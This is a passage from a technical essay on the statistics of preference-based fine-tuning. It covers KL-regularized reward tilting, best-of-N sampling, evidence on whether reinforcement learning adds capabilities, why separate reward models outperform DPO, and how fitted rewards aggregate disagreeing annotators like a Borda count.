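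Korbak and colleagues said they could not explain why reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence during Anthropic's training runs. The tilt predicts this if the rewards of reference responses are normally distributed with standard deviation σ. It then raises the average reward by σ²/β at a divergence of σ²/(2β²), so the gain is σ√(2 KL). *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proves that no policy can gain more at that divergence when rewards are normal.

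The analogy with Bayes' rule is imperfect. A posterior normally becomes more concentrated as evidence accumulates. With human feedback, more comparisons make the fitted reward more accurate, but the size of the update depends on β, which the developer chooses.

### Learning a target distribution instead

*Beyond RLHF* (2025) turns this limit into an objection. If β stays fixed, the policy remains tied to the reference policy however much data arrives. If β shrinks toward zero as data accumulates, the policy collapses onto the top response. The paper's alternative is to assume that there is an ideal language model π\*, the target, and to treat comparisons as evidence about it:

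P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = π\*(y₁)^s / ( π\*(y₁)^s + π\*(y₂)^s ).

This is the Bradley–Terry model with s log π\*(y) as the reward. The exponent s (γ in the paper) is the annotators' sharpness. If one response is twice as likely as another under the target, annotators pick the likelier one 67% of the time at s = 1 and 59% at s = 0.5.

The simplest of the paper's three methods chooses the policy that makes the recorded choices most probable under this formula. With probability at least 1 − δ, the policy π̂ that it learns from n comparisons satisfies

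average of KL(π\*, π̂) over prompts ≤ constant × (C/s²) × log(N/δ) / n.

N is the number of policies the learner can choose from, and C measures coverage. The theorem assumes that the target is one of the N policies and that the log-probabilities stay within a fixed range. The constant can grow exponentially with that range. Another of the methods, which is close to standard RLHF, maximizes the fitted reward plus s times the policy's entropy (a measure of how varied its outputs are). It also has a 1/n guarantee.

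Distribution learning and the tilt can produce different policies from the same feedback. Suppose the target writes A and B equally often, while the reference policy writes A 90% of the time. Annotators then split evenly, so the fitted rewards are equal and the tilt leaves the policy at 90–10 for every β, whereas distribution learning moves it to 50–50. That change is justified if an even split means that an ideal model would write the two responses equally often, but not if it means only that they are equally good.

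The second interpretation is hard to believe when responses differ in length. Suppose the target gives each token a probability of one half, so that a particular 5-token answer has probability 1/32 and a particular 200-token answer about 6 × 10^(−61). Even at s = 0.05, under the formula, annotators would choose the short answer 99.9% of the time. Real annotators judge the quality of the answer they see, which does not depend on how many other ways it could have been written.

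The methods still work reasonably well. The entropy method had a win rate of 84% against human-written summaries of Reddit posts, compared with 82% for standard RLHF, using a 6.9-billion-parameter model and GPT-4 as judge. The simplest method had a win rate of 59%, compared with 56% for DPO. But the practical versions of all three methods add back the KL penalty that the theorems leave out, so these results do not show that comparisons can replace the prior.

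### How far a response can rise

The guarantee for greedy sampling relied on a limit to how much the tilt can change a response's probability. The tilt multiplies each reference probability by exp(r/β)/Z, where Z is the average of exp(r/β) over responses from the reference policy. If rewards lie between r_min and r_max, then exp(r/β) and Z both lie between exp(r_min/β) and exp(r_max/β). Their ratio is therefore at least exp(−R/β) and at most exp(R/β), where R = r_max − r_min.

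Suppose a prompt has one excellent response, which the reference policy gives once in a billion tries, and its reward is 1 higher than that of every other response. At β = 0.1, the reweighting factor is e^10, or about 22,000. This raises the response's probability to about 2 in 100,000, so a user would still almost never see it. At β = 0.05, the factor is e^20, or about 485 million, and the probability after rescaling is 33%.

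A response with reference probability p becomes about as likely as all other responses combined when its reward advantage divided by β reaches log(1/p), which is 20.7 when p is one in a billion. The same calculation applies to a group of responses, with p as their total probability, whether the group is all correct proofs of a theorem or responses that annotators overrate.

Real training can move a policy far enough to make very rare responses near-certain. Doing this for a group of responses with a one-in-a-billion probability requires a KL divergence of at least 20.7, and *Beyond RLHF* measured a divergence of 24.4 for its 6.9-billion-parameter RLHF policy. Much of that divergence probably came from changes in wording that nobody cares about, but the KL penalty alone does not guarantee that rare behavior stays rare.

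Sampling is a tighter constraint, because a million samples from the current policy have only about a 0.1% chance of including a one-in-a-billion response. The exact tilt raises the probability of such a response even if it is never sampled, but a training run usually gets no signal from it.

### Best-of-N sampling

Developers can also reweight a model without training it. Best-of-N sampling draws N responses from the reference policy and returns the one with the highest reward. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, derive its distribution. Let F(y) be the probability that a reference response scores no higher than y, and F⁻(y) the probability that it scores strictly lower. If no two responses tie, best-of-N returns y with probability

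F(y)^N − F⁻(y)^N.

The probability that best-of-N sampling returns a response y is at most N times y's reference probability, since y can be selected only if it is among the N draws. Raising a one-in-a-billion response to 2 in 100,000 therefore takes about 22,000 samples, which matches the factor by which the tilt raised it at β = 0.1.

The next table compares best-of-4 with a tilt of equal divergence in the three-response example.

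| Policy | A | B | C | Average reward | Divergence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reference | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Best of 4 | 0.13 | 0.53 | 0.34 | 1.21 | 0.52 |
| Tilt, β = 0.76 | 0.19 | 0.36 | 0.45 | 1.25 | 0.52 |

The tilt has a slightly higher expected reward because it is the best policy at its divergence. Best-of-N uses only the ranking of the rewards, so it gives B more probability and C less than the reward gaps justify. But it doesn't need the scale of the rewards, which may not be recoverable from comparisons.

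When each response is very unlikely on its own, best-of-N multiplies reference probabilities by about N × F^(N−1). This is a tilt with log F as the reward and 1/(N − 1) as β. Balasundaram and Rameshwar (2026), in *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory*, prove that for single-step outputs with continuous rewards, best-of-N and tilting by the reward itself coincide exactly when log F is a linear function of the reward. For long texts, they prove that the per-token divergence between the two methods goes to zero, assuming that the reward is a sum over adjacent tokens and that N grows exponentially with length. A softer version of best-of-N picks among the N samples with probability proportional to exp(reward/β). *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) proves that this version's divergence from the reward tilt shrinks like 1/N.

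Best-of-N is evidence for the reweighting account because the model's weights never change. Beirami and colleagues cite several studies in which best-of-N matched or beat KL-penalized reinforcement learning at the same divergence. They also prove that, as judged by the reward, best-of-N beats a single reference response at most N/(N + 1) of the time (80% for N = 4 and 94% for N = 16). Such win rates therefore don't require any new ability. However, the divergence of best-of-N from the reference model is at most log N − (N − 1)/N, so matching the divergence of 24.4 above would take around 100 billion samples. Training can therefore move a model much further from the reference than sampling can in practice.

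### Whether training can add abilities

Language models compute token probabilities with a softmax, which exponentiates a score for each token and rescales, so every token, and therefore every string, has a probability above zero. *The Hidden Link Between RLHF and Contrastive Learning* (Lv, Sun and colleagues, 2025) concludes that human feedback cannot extend what a model is capable of, because reweighting cannot raise a probability of zero. The paper counts a model as capable of answering a question if it gives the correct answer a probability above zero. The limit therefore never applies, since even an untrained network can already answer every question under this definition.

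To test whether feedback reweights what the pretrained model can already do, researchers look at how many attempts the model needs to solve a problem. They use pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Nearly all the experiments use verifiable rewards, where a program checks the final answer or runs the code, with no human annotator.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model was ahead by about 9 points at 128 attempts. Lucky guesses do not seem to explain the base models' lead. The researchers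 read the base model's solutions to the 25 hardest grade-school problems it solved, and found at least one solution with valid reasoning for 24 of them.

Later experiments with verifiable rewards found similar patterns. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 problems that a small model got wrong before training and right afterwards. The base model solved all 29 within 64 attempts. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), training Qwen3-14B raised pass@1 by 2.1 points and lowered pass@64 from 66.7% to 63.3%.

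These results support the view that training mostly makes existing solutions more frequent. But the tilt does not predict the fall at large k. If correct answers earn 1 and wrong ones 0, the tilt raises the probability of a correct answer on every problem where it is not already certain, so pass@k should rise at every k. The decline must come from training that does not reach the tilted distribution. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) gives part of the reason, which is that a problem with no correct sample provides nothing to reinforce. Updates from easier problems also change the same weights and can make the rare solution rarer. The paper argues that a suitable sequence of problems can overcome this barrier.

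*Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) also used verifiable rewards and found direct evidence against a ceiling. It trained models to use tools over several steps, and their lead over the base model widened as k grew. Yet it describes the mechanism as reweighting, because training favored the base model's strategies that more often led to a correct answer.

These two findings are compatible, because small changes compound over many steps. Suppose a task takes ten steps and the base model gets each one right 10% of the time. It completes the task once in 10 billion attempts. If training raises each step to 60%, the model succeeds 0.6% of the time, and 1,000 attempts will almost certainly include a success. Making each step six times as likely makes the whole solution 60 million times as likely, which for practical purposes gives the model a new ability.

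Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, found that training with verifiable rewards raised a 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 10.0% to 19.3% on 120 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. They then generated answers with the base model, but substituted the trained model's most likely token wherever the two models' most likely tokens differed. This changed about 4% of tokens and recovered 90.5% of the gain. Just forcing the base model to begin with "Alright" recovered 35% of the gain.

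This change is larger than it looks, because 4% of a 6,200-token response is about 250 tokens, and the base model gave each of them a probability below one half. The divergence from the base model is therefore at least 250 × log 2, or about 170. Zhang and colleagues also tried to sharpen the base model by sampling responses in proportion to the fourth power of their probability, but this brought no consistent gain on AIME. That result is evidence against the idea that the base model's most probable responses are its best, but not against the tilt, which can raise the probability of unlikely responses if they earn more reward.

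There is less evidence from human feedback. *How RLHF actually works*, an Interconnects blog post from the GPT-4 period, described RLHF as a form of style transfer that does not add base capabilities, and noted that it had historically had little effect on standard benchmarks. The publisher Manning's summary of a later RLHF textbook says that RLHF mainly changes style, tone and format but also improves benchmark scores. Neither observation settles whether RLHF only reweights what the pretrained model can already do, because reweighting alone could also improve scores on the first attempt.

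### How few comparisons are enough

Two hypotheses attribute most of an aligned model's abilities to pretraining. The superficial alignment hypothesis, from a 2023 paper on a model called LIMA, is that a model acquires nearly all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and alignment teaches it which format to use when interacting with users. The evidence was that 1,000 carefully chosen examples were enough to produce a good assistant. The broader elicitation hypothesis is that later training draws out latent abilities, which may include ways of reasoning as well as format. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) makes the strongest claim, that no amount of later training can elicit a capability the model never acquired in pretraining.

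*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) makes the first hypothesis measurable by asking how long a program must be to reach a given score on a task. The program can use the pretrained model, which doesn't count towards its length, and may contain a prompt, training examples or changes to the weights. On grade-school mathematics, the pretrained models scored between 2.6% and 29.6% without help. A program of 4,358 bits, about half a kilobyte, raised the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 to 72.2%, and one of about 150 kilobytes raised it to 78.4%.

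Critics of the superficial alignment hypothesis had objected that scores keep improving as developers add training data. Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply that the hypothesis should specify a target score, since the last few points can require far more information than the first fifty. For one smaller model, performance on the same task leveled off only with programs of about 6 gigabytes. Reaching a good score can therefore take little information even when reaching the best achievable score takes a lot, and "superficial" fits the former much better.

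LIMA's use of 1,000 examples does not mean that 1,000 comparisons are enough, because its examples were complete written answers, each of which can carry hundreds of bits that the model could not have predicted. A choice between two responses carries at most one bit, and less when annotators are unreliable. At a reward gap of 1, a choice carries at most 0.16 bits about which response is better. At that rate, 4,358 bits correspond to about 27,000 comparisons. This figure is only a rough guide, because many programs might do equally well and the comparisons need not single out one.

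The theorems in the measurement account suggest the same conclusion. In the greedy sampling result, the number of comparisons needed grows with log N, where N is the number of candidate reward functions. If 4,358 bits were enough to specify any reward worth considering, log N would be about 3,000, regardless of how many weights the model has. Pretraining would then reduce the need for comparisons by leaving fewer plausible ways to behave. Nobody has shown that human preferences are this simple, and the 4,358-bit figure comes from arithmetic word problems, so it is weak evidence about how many bits a reward for honesty would need.

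Aouad and colleagues measured how the gain from feedback grows with the number of comparisons, using a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of human annotators. They trained smaller reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and recorded the highest true reward that best-of-N could reach with each. The gain from M comparisons was roughly proportional to √(log M). Their theory treats feedback as a search for the best response among those annotators compared, and the highest of M normally distributed rewards grows at this rate. If the gain were exactly proportional to √(log M), 1,000 comparisons would give 71% of the gain from a million.

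## Why a separate reward model helps: judging is simpler than writing

The reweighting account explains why a modest number of comparisons can change a model so much, but not why developers should train a reward model first. DPO has the same exponential tilt as its target and trains the policy directly on the comparisons. A reward model learns only from those comparisons, so it cannot contain more information about people's preferences than the comparisons do, and it may lose some. Using the reward model to label new responses from the policy adds no information about those preferences either, because no person sees the responses.

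Yet the two-stage method with online sampling usually works better than offline training. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) note in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that developers of the most capable models use it, and that academic, industrial and open-source comparisons have all found it better. They ask what the extra stage contributes.

### Why the detour should make no difference

Under ideal conditions, a separate reward model contributes nothing. Every policy π defines a reward function that scores each response by its log-probability, log π(y | x). Suppose the reward model can represent exactly these functions. To keep the algebra short, assume also that β = 1 and that the penalty favors variety in the responses rather than closeness to a reference policy.

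The two-stage method first picks the reward function that makes the recorded choices most probable. This function must be log π̂ for some policy π̂. The method then computes the best policy for that reward, which is π̂ itself, because the best policy's probabilities are proportional to exp(log π̂(y | x)). Direct training searches the same candidates with the same loss, so it also finds π̂.

Maximum likelihood always has this property. For example, the maximum likelihood estimate of a square's side is the square root of the maximum likelihood estimate of its area. A second theorem by Swamy and colleagues adds back the reference policy and shows that the two-stage method and DPO agree if the policy class contains the policy DPO would choose from all possible policies.

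Neither theorem requires much data or good coverage. Even with ten comparisons, both methods reach the same policy, though it may be a bad one. If the methods consistently differ, at least one of the theorems' conditions must not hold. The two function classes may differ, the optimization may be inexact, or training may favor some functions in a class over others that fit equally well.

### The summarization experiments

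To find the cause, Swamy and colleagues trained Pythia models, a family of open language models, to summarize Reddit posts. The policy and the reward model started from the same fine-tuned checkpoint and learned from the same comparisons. The reward model had only one extra linear layer. Offline and online training both used the DPO loss. For online training, the researchers sampled 25 summaries per prompt from the current policy, ranked them with the reward model, and ran DPO on the best and worst.

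The gap remained, with online training's win rate 10 to 12 points higher than offline DPO's when GPT-4o was the judge, and it hardly changed with the size of the dataset. A round of online training with no new human labels also improved a policy that had already been trained with offline DPO. The improved policy scored better on the penalized likelihood objective too, which doesn't involve GPT-4o, so GPT-4o's preferences can't fully explain the improvement.

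The researchers then tested four rival explanations.

| Possible explanation | Test | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Online training stays closer to the reference policy | Use the same regularizer in both methods | The gap remained |
| Extra samples make the optimization easier | Nearly triple the online training set by adding prompts | Almost no gain |
| Reward models make better use of varied data | Draw all the comparisons from one policy | Online training still improved the DPO policy |
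| Reward models generalize better to unfamiliar responses | Compare accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar responses | Reward models did better on both |

The difference in the last row is real. An ordinary reward model predicted held-out human choices better than one that scores a response by summing its tokens' log-probabilities. DPO's version of that score, which also subtracts the reference policy's log-probabilities, did worst. The models ranked in the same order when picking the best of N new summaries. All three started from the same checkpoint and used the same data, so we still need to know why the ordinary reward model learned more.

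### Simple judges and complicated writers

The remaining explanation is that judging a summary is simpler than writing one. Computer scientists believe many problems have this generation-verification gap. For example, checking a sudoku solution is much easier than finding one.

Such a gap matters because neural networks tend to learn simple functions from fewer examples than complicated ones. If training treated all functions in a class alike, the gap would make no difference, because the two classes in the equivalence theorem are the same size. If the true reward is simple, the first stage finds it, or something close, from limited data. The second stage then computes a policy for that reward, however complicated the policy is. Direct training has to learn the complicated policy from the comparisons. Swamy and colleagues prove that the two-stage method amounts to maximum likelihood over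 only those policies that are optimal for simple rewards, again provided the policy class can represent them. They know of no practical way to impose that restriction without learning a reward first.

A two-token example shows why the policy is more complex than the reward model. Suppose a response earns a reward of 1 if its second token is good and 0 otherwise. The reward model only has to recognize good second tokens, but the policy must also choose a first token. If the reference policy follows first token A with a good token 90% of the time and first token B with a good token 10% of the time, then at β = 1 the tilt multiplies A's probability by 0.9e + 0.1 = 2.55 and B's by 0.1e + 0.9 = 1.17, before rescaling. The right probability for each token depends on everything that might follow it, and a policy trained directly on comparisons has to learn these probabilities for every opening of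 every response.

If this explanation is right, the advantage should vanish when judging is as hard as writing. Swamy and colleagues tested this in two ways. When they limited summaries to two words, online training improved the win rate by only about 1%. They also replaced human preferences with ROUGE-L, a metric that counts the words a summary shares, in order, with a human-written one. To judge summaries by this metric, a model would have to know the human-written summary, and it could then write that summary itself. Online training gave no improvement in this second test, although another pass of offline DPO raised the score slightly, so there was still room to improve.

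These are the most informative results in the paper, but other explanations fit them too. There are far fewer two-word summaries than full-length ones, so a fixed dataset covers them better. ROUGE-L scores a summary by its overlap with a human-written one, and no reward model can learn the text of human summaries it has never seen. Any explanation that relies on an accurate reward model therefore predicts no gain with ROUGE-L.

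There is some independent evidence that judging summaries is simple. Swamy and colleagues found that a reward model much smaller than the policy picked out good summaries about as well as one of equal size, and that a much larger one did no better. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026), which trains models on pairwise judgments of their writing, adds weaker support. It reports that win rates against the untrained model rose from 54.6% at 0.6 billion parameters to 75.2% at 14 billion. This fits its prediction that the generation-verification gap grows with model size, but larger models may also just learn more from any training signal.

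### Counting features

Two theoretical comparisons make the statistical argument precise. *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization* (Nika, Mandal and colleagues, 2024) assumes that rewards are linear in d_R features and that log-probabilities are linear in d_P features, up to rescaling. Leaving aside the regret added by the KL penalty, the regret after n comparisons is about √(d_R/n) for the two-stage method and d_P/(βn) for DPO. DPO doesn't get the full benefit of the faster 1/n rate, because the regret added by the penalty grows with β. The best β is about √(d_P/n), which gives a regret of about √(d_P/n). If the policy needs 100 times as many features as the reward, DPO needs 100 times as many comparisons to get the same bound.

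In a language model, however, the policy and the reward model usually share nearly all their features. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) shows that DPO can need more data even when both have the same number of features, d. In the paper's example, there are two tokens, and the reward of the first depends on only k of its d features. As in the example above, DPO must also learn a term for how well the likely continuations score, and this term can involve all d features. A standard method for sparse problems learns the reward with error of about √(k log d / n), while DPO's error is at least about d/n.

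With d = 4,000, k = 10 and n = 10,000, the two expressions are 0.09 and 0.4 before constants. The first shrinks more slowly as n grows, so it is no longer smaller once there are about 190,000 comparisons. An estimator that is harder to compute has an error of k log d / n and keeps its advantage. The proof also assumes the second token's weights are known and uses a method that looks for sparse solutions, which ordinary reward-model training does not do explicitly. In a small experiment with GPT-2 and between 1,000 and 9,000 comparisons, Shi and colleagues found that reward models outperformed DPO's implicit reward as data became scarce.

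### When a class is too small

More data would eventually remove these differences. Shi and colleagues also study the case where comparisons are unlimited and optimization is exact, but the reward class or the policy class is too small to contain the right answer.

| | Policy class contains the best policy | Policy class does not contain it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Reward class contains the true reward** | Both methods find the best policy | The two-stage method finds the best available policy, and DPO can do worse |
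| **Reward class does not contain it** | DPO finds the best policy, and the two-stage method can do worse | Either can win, and they tie if the classes match |

When only the policy class is too small, fresh human labels on DPO's own samples do not always close its gap with the two-stage method. When the policy and reward classes are both too small and match each other, online DPO with fresh labels can beat both offline DPO and the two-stage method. A reward model trained once is most accurate on responses in the original dataset, whereas fresh comparisons improve the fit on the current policy's responses.

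Nika and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for the case where only the reward class is too small. The two-stage method can retain an error of up to twice the mismatch between the true reward and the best available one, regardless of how much data it has, while DPO can reduce its extra error by lowering β as the dataset grows. Shi and colleagues expect this case to be less common than the one where the policy class is too small, because real rewards are often simple but the matching policies are complex.

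### A preference reversal with three responses

Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025) explain DPO's weakness with a small policy class geometrically. In *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, they prove that DPO projects the true reward onto the set of rewards that its policies can express. It picks the reward in that set whose predicted choices are closest to the annotators' choices, weighting each pair of responses by how often annotators compared it. If the set contains the true reward, this weighting makes no difference. Otherwise, it can change which response the policy favors.

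Their smallest example has three responses and one adjustable number, θ. Responses A, B and C have true rewards 2, 1 and 0, and the policy gives them probabilities proportional to e^(−θ), e^θ and 1. The reference policy has θ = 0, so it makes all three equally likely. At β = 1, the policy can represent only rewards of the form (−θ, θ, 0), up to a constant. It can raise B relative to C only by lowering A.

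Suppose nearly all the comparisons are between B and C, and annotators pick B 73% of the time. DPO matches this rate by setting θ = 1, which makes the best response the least likely.

| Training at β = 1 | A | B | C | Average true reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (reference policy) | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| DPO, mostly B against C | 0.09 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.85 |
| DPO, mostly A against B | 0.51 | 0.19 | 0.31 | 1.20 |
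| DPO, mostly A against C | 0.87 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 1.75 |
| Two-stage, with the true reward | 0.66 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 1.42 |

The failure occurs without unusual annotator mistakes, and it persists with unlimited data, exact optimization and a reference policy that covers every response. The policy in the fourth row has the highest average reward, but it moves further from the reference policy, and the added penalty outweighs the added reward. Its value after the penalty is 1.09, compared with 1.15 for the two-stage method.

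The two-stage method does well here because its reward model can represent the true reward. If the reward model too could express only rewards of the form (−θ, θ, 0), it would learn the same wrong reward and, by the equivalence theorem, produce the same final policy. The example therefore shows the danger of a restricted reward class, and a separate reward model helps only if its class is less restricted.

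Gopalan and colleagues propose a repair, AuxDPO, that adds an adjustable number to the implicit reward of every response in the dataset. A penalty limits these numbers to reward changes that would leave the two-stage solution unchanged, under an approximation that is accurate when β is large. In the example, they can raise or lower the rewards of A and B only by equal amounts. The true rewards (2, 1, 0) then split into (0.5, −0.5, 0), which the policy can represent, and (1.5, 1.5, 0), which the added numbers supply. This gives θ = −0.5/β, which favors A regardless of which pair annotators compared most often.

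Gopalan and colleagues trained Llama 3.1-8B on a general preference dataset and measured its accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions. Accuracy rose from 25.4% to 27.1% with DPO and to 39.3% with AuxDPO. The large gain with AuxDPO doesn't show that a restricted policy class was the problem, since its free numbers could also help by absorbing noisy labels.

Real policies may have too much freedom in fitting the pairs they train on. In *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026) trained models on randomly flipped labels. A model with DPO's implicit reward memorized the labels completely, while a reward model with the same backbone stayed at chance. A policy that can fit any set of labels has the capacity to fit the true ones. The restriction could still matter for responses outside the dataset, because the same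 weights determine their probabilities.

### What a guarantee for DPO covers

DPO has its own guarantees. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (Wills, Li and colleagues, 2026) treats DPO as a classifier that predicts which response annotators will prefer. Its contextual preference accuracy is how often training raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the other one. This accuracy falls short of the best possible by at most √(2 × excess loss), where the excess loss is DPO's average loss minus the lowest average loss any predictor could achieve.

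They bound the excess loss by three terms. One shrinks as the network grows, another as comparisons accumulate, and the third depends only on how far the preferences depart from Bradley–Terry. The third is computed by taking three responses and adding the log-odds of the first beating the second, the second beating the third, and the third beating the first. Under Bradley–Terry the sum is zero. If annotators prefer A to B, B to C and A to C, each 73% of the time, the sum is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, even though their ranking is consistent. Bradley–Terry would require them to prefer A to C 88% of the time. Wills and colleagues prove that when preference probabilities stay away from 0 and 1 and the scores are bounded, this departure leaves a minimum excess loss that a larger network cannot remove.

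A high score on this measure does not guarantee better responses, as Wills and colleagues state. Suppose training lowers the preferred response's probability from 10% to 2% and the other's from 10% to 1%. This counts as a success, although 17 percentage points have moved to responses that may be worse than both. In the reversal example, DPO raised B relative to C, which was the right change for nearly every comparison in the dataset, but the average reward still fell.

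### Better samples from a better policy

The other main explanation for the online advantage is that annotators compare better responses as the policy improves. Suppose the reference policy gives two excellent responses 1% of the time each. Among 10,000 pairs drawn from it, we expect only 2 to compare those two responses. If a first round of training raises each to 30%, the next 10,000 pairs include about 1,800 such comparisons. Each round therefore produces more information about the responses a good policy would give.

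Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, turn this into a theorem. In every round, annotators compare n pairs of responses from the current policy, and DPO fits a new policy to their choices, always with the original reference policy. Let r be the distance between the weights of the current policy and those of the target, which is the exponential tilt of the true reward. Let C(r) be a coverage coefficient, which is larger when samples from a policy at that distance reveal less about the target. It can grow as fast as e^(2r). Up to constants and logarithms,

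(next distance)² ≤ C(current distance) / n.

A smaller distance improves coverage, and better coverage reduces the distance again. If the reference policy is at distance R and the batch size n is larger than about C(R), the distance shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds, by at least a fixed factor each round, until it reaches about R/√n. The final accuracy therefore still depends on the batch size. An offline method always has the coverage of the reference policy, so in the worst case it needs about C(R)/ε² comparisons to reach distance ε. Online DPO needs about R²/ε² or C(R) log(R/ε), whichever is larger. With C(R) = 10,000, R = 5 and ε = 0.1, the offline method needs a million comparisons and online DPO needs 39,000.

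The proof assumes choices that follow the Bradley–Terry model, log-probabilities that are linear in known features, and a target within the policy class. Kim and colleagues also show that useful comparisons can come from a fixed distribution, designed beforehand to cover all the features, as well as from the current policy. If half of each batch comes from this fixed distribution, two rounds are enough and the number of comparisons no longer depends on C(R).

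### How well the evidence separates the explanations

The coverage theorem cannot explain the experiments of Swamy and colleagues, because it applies only when annotators label every new batch, and in those experiments a fixed reward model supplied the labels. Kim and colleagues point out that training then converges to the preferences of whatever supplies the labels, so better coverage cannot correct the reward model's mistakes. The coverage explanation therefore applies most clearly when people judge fresh samples, and the simple-verifier explanation when developers reuse old comparisons.

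Fresh samples can still help in the second situation, because the policy then trains on the reward model's scores for responses that the dataset lacks. A result from Swamy and colleagues suggests that this matters. When all the comparisons came from the fine-tuned policy, online training that also started from that policy only matched offline DPO. Online training helped once it sampled from the policy that DPO had already improved. If a simpler verifier were enough, we would expect some gain when starting from the fine-tuned policy too.

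Zhang, Zhou and Cai come closest to measuring the two effects separately. They treated a large reward model as the true reward, used it to label comparisons, and trained Pythia models with 2.8 billion parameters. One method trained a separate reward model on the comparisons, then trained the policy offline on the same pairs, using the reward model's predicted probabilities as targets and no new responses. Another ran three rounds of online DPO with labels from a reward model. The table shows win rates in percent, averaged over comparisons with the starting model's responses and with the dataset's preferred responses.

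| Training | No labels flipped | 30% flipped | 45% flipped |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Offline DPO | 63.3 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Offline, with the reward model's probabilities | 68.0 | 59.6 | 39.9 |
| Online DPO, three rounds | 72.7 | 54.4 | 11.3 |

When no labels were flipped, the reward model's predictions closed half the gap between offline and online training without any fresh samples. Predicted probabilities are less noisy than single choices, which could help regardless of which model produced them. But the policy did worse when Zhang, Zhou and Cai used DPO's implicit reward to produce the probabilities instead. So the separate reward model itself helps, and fresh samples plausibly account for much of the other half of the gap.

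The results with noisy labels show how much online training depends on the reward model. With 45% of labels flipped, the comparisons contain very little information, and repeated rounds of optimization against a bad reward model left the policy far worse than offline DPO. Using the reward model's probabilities also helped less outside the controlled setting. On AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark, it raised the length-adjusted win rate of Llama-3-8B from 18.2% with DPO to 19.3%.

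There is therefore fairly strong evidence that a separate reward model learns more from the same comparisons, at least for models of a few billion parameters, but weaker evidence that this is because judging is simpler than writing. These studies did not directly measure the complexity of a reward or a policy. A reward model also differs from DPO's implicit reward in its output layer, which produces one score instead of a probability for every token. A cleaner test would vary the sources of the labels and the responses independently, with people and a reward model judging the same fresh samples in separate conditions.

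## Feedback as votes: what a single reward does with disagreement

Annotators can disagree because one of them has made an error or because they want different things. The measurement and verifier accounts allow only for error, because they assume that all annotators share one true reward. But if 60% of annotators like jokes in an answer and 40% dislike them, neither group is mistaken, and a developer who fits one reward to all their choices is deciding whose preferences win. Social choice theory, the mathematical study of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision, treats any such procedure as a voting rule, with annotators as the voters, responses as the candidates, and the fitted reward as the result of the election.

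### Why fitted rewards follow the Borda count

The Borda score of a response is the probability that a random annotator prefers it to a random response from the comparison set. Halpern and colleagues give a short proof that Bradley–Terry fitting ranks responses by this score if comparisons are unlimited and the reward model can give each response any score. For a fixed prompt, let D be the distribution from which developers draw responses to compare, and let P(y, z) be the share of annotators who prefer y to z, with P(y, y) = ½.

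1. The fit minimizes the average of −P(y, z) log σ( r(y) − r(z) ) over pairs drawn from D.
2. At the minimum, the derivative with respect to each r(y) is zero. This gives

   average over z of σ( r(y) − r(z) ) = average over z of P(y, z).

The right-hand side is the Borda score of y, so the fitted model predicts every response's average win rate correctly.
3. The left-hand side equals f(r(y)), where f(t) is the average of σ(t − r(z)) over z. The function f is the same for every response and increases with t.
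4. So one response has a higher fitted reward than another exactly when it has a higher Borda score.

No step requires annotators to follow the Bradley–Terry model. The equation in step 2 appears in Ernst Zermelo's 1929 paper on scoring tournaments. If annotators share one reward and choose according to Bradley–Terry, the Borda order is also the order of the true rewards, so the voting and measurement accounts agree. The accounts differ when no single reward fits the choices.

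### When the majority loses

Suppose 51 annotators rank three responses A, B, C and 49 rank them B, C, A. They compare all three pairs equally often.

| Response | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average win rate | Fitted reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | – | 51% | 51% | 0.51 | 0 |
| B | 49% | – | 100% | 0.745 | 0.71 |
| C | 49% | 0% | – | 0.245 | −0.80 |

A majority prefers A to each of the others, which makes A the Condorcet winner, but B has the highest fitted reward. The fitted model predicts that B beats A 67% of the time, while the true figure is 49%. It overestimates B because each response has only one score, and B's score must also account for its unanimous wins over C. If the reference policy produces all three responses equally often, the exponential tilt produces B 58% of the time at β = 1 and 99.9% at β = 0.1.

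This result isn't obviously bad, since 49 annotators rank A last and none rank B last. Halpern and colleagues describe Borda as a rule that rewards broad acceptability, but they also report the classic complaint that it favors bland options over distinctive ones.

The role of C is harder to defend. If annotators had compared only A and B, A would have won 51 to 49. B wins because the developer happened to include C, which everyone thinks is worse than B.

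A majority much larger than 51% can also lose. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives an example in which three out of five people rank blue first, yet red wins the Borda count. More generally, suppose there are m responses, and some annotators rank A first and B second, while the rest rank B first and A last. B wins the Borda count as long as the share who rank A first is below (m − 1)/m, which is 67% for three responses and 90% for ten.

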